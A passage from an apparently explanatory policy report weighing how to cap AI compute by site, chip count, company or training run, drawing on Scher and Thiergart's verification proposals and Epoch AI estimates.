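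The main drawback would be disputes over halls in the middle zone. Two of the four projects in the table, Memphis and Prometheus, have such halls. A company planning one would at least know the default and could ask for a ruling before building.

The rule must also require companies to report changes, because a new chip owner or tenant can merge two separate facilities, and a faster link can undermine a company's proof that two halls operate separately. Annual reports would be too slow. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic announced its agreement to use Colossus 1 on 6 May 2026 and expected access to more than 300 MW within the month. Companies should therefore need approval before making changes that could merge two facilities, but could report other changes within a few days of making them.

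This rule would work reasonably well for inspection, although a cap meant to keep visits manageable might also count unrelated neighbors. It would not limit training across the Fairwater sites. A law meant to do that would need a separate limit on training jobs that run across sites, wherever the chips are.

### The case for counting chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking AI chips from the factory instead of tracking data centers.

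The first is that governments could hide small data centers. A site with 5,000 H100s needs about 6 MW, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes use. Twenty such sites could train a model together on 100,000 chips. Scher and Thiergart think a government determined to break a treaty could easily afford this, even if it cost 30% more than using one large site. Newer chips make hiding easier because they need less power. At the efficiency Epoch projects for Microsoft's halls at Abilene, the equivalent of 5,000 H100s would need only about 2 MW of IT power.

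Their second reason is that chips are closer to what an AI agreement regulates. Most data centers do non-AI work, which used more than 80% of the industry's power at the time. Inspectors would have to visit hundreds of sites, some with classified government networks, just to check whether they held AI chips.

The third is that very few companies can make advanced chips, and production depends on fewer than 20 factories. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a worldwide registry in which manufacturers would report how many chips they make, what the chips can do and who buys them. Inspectors would compare these reports with factory logs, customs documents and the purchases of large cloud companies.

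The argument about hidden sites is strong for a treaty between rivals, but weaker for a domestic cap on very large campuses. Nobody can hide a 1 GW campus from satellites. Scher and Thiergart accept that watching data centers may be enough for domestic regulation, where companies are generally more law-abiding and have fewer ways to hide chips. Their argument gets stronger as the cap gets lower, because a low cap gives companies a reason to use many small sites.

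The second objection is easier to meet, because a cap can be limited to sites with AI chips. A registry would help with the third by making a site cap easier to enforce. Suppose a company has bought 500,000 H100e of chips, and inspectors find 440,000 at its declared sites. The company would have to account for the other 60,000, which is enough for twelve hidden sites of 5,000 each.

But a registry doesn't limit anything by itself. A law that caps the chips at each site still needs a boundary test, and one that caps each company's chips needs rules on affiliates and tenants. Either law also has to define an AI chip. Scher and Thiergart point out that the United States had to revise its definition for export controls, and they warn that people might one day train large models on pooled gaming chips.

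Even if regulators tracked chips from the factory, they would still need to look at buildings. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues combines supply-chain records with inspections, satellite images and electricity data. It even suggests visiting aluminum smelters, which use a lot of power, to check that nobody has secretly converted them into data centers.

### Counting companies or training runs

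With a cap on each company's total, a regulator would not have to measure distances, and a company would gain nothing by splitting a campus or moving a hall 11 miles away. However, a company with no other sites could put its whole allowance in one place, so the cap would do little to keep sites small enough to inspect. The regulator would also still have to settle disputes over ownership, such as whether Oracle's halls at Abilene count toward Oracle's total or OpenAI's.

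A limit on training runs would directly restrict the activity that many people worry about, but it would be harder to enforce. Scher and Thiergart describe how inspectors could re-run a sample of a company's declared jobs to check that its records are true. Between rival governments, the re-runs would have to take place in a data center that both sides trusted.

Scher and Thiergart find a physical method more promising. Inspectors could check that chips were in groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to everything else. The slow links could carry a model's answers to users but not the much larger updates that training normally requires. A campus could run any number of these groups without being able to train a large model efficiently, so its boundary would matter much less. The method wouldn't work for a campus that was allowed to train models, and training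 methods that exchange less data could make it less effective at other campuses.

Better algorithms would loosen any of these limits over time. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that training becomes about three times more efficient each year. At that rate, a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed about 1,000 in 2024. A legislature would have to keep lowering the cap to preserve its effect, whether it applied to sites, companies or training runs.

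The main practical advantage of counting sites is that a regulator can act early. Epoch AI estimates that the first building at Abilene took about 16 months from land clearing to full operation, which leaves time to settle a boundary dispute before the chips are running. By contrast, a company can start a training run across existing sites within hours.
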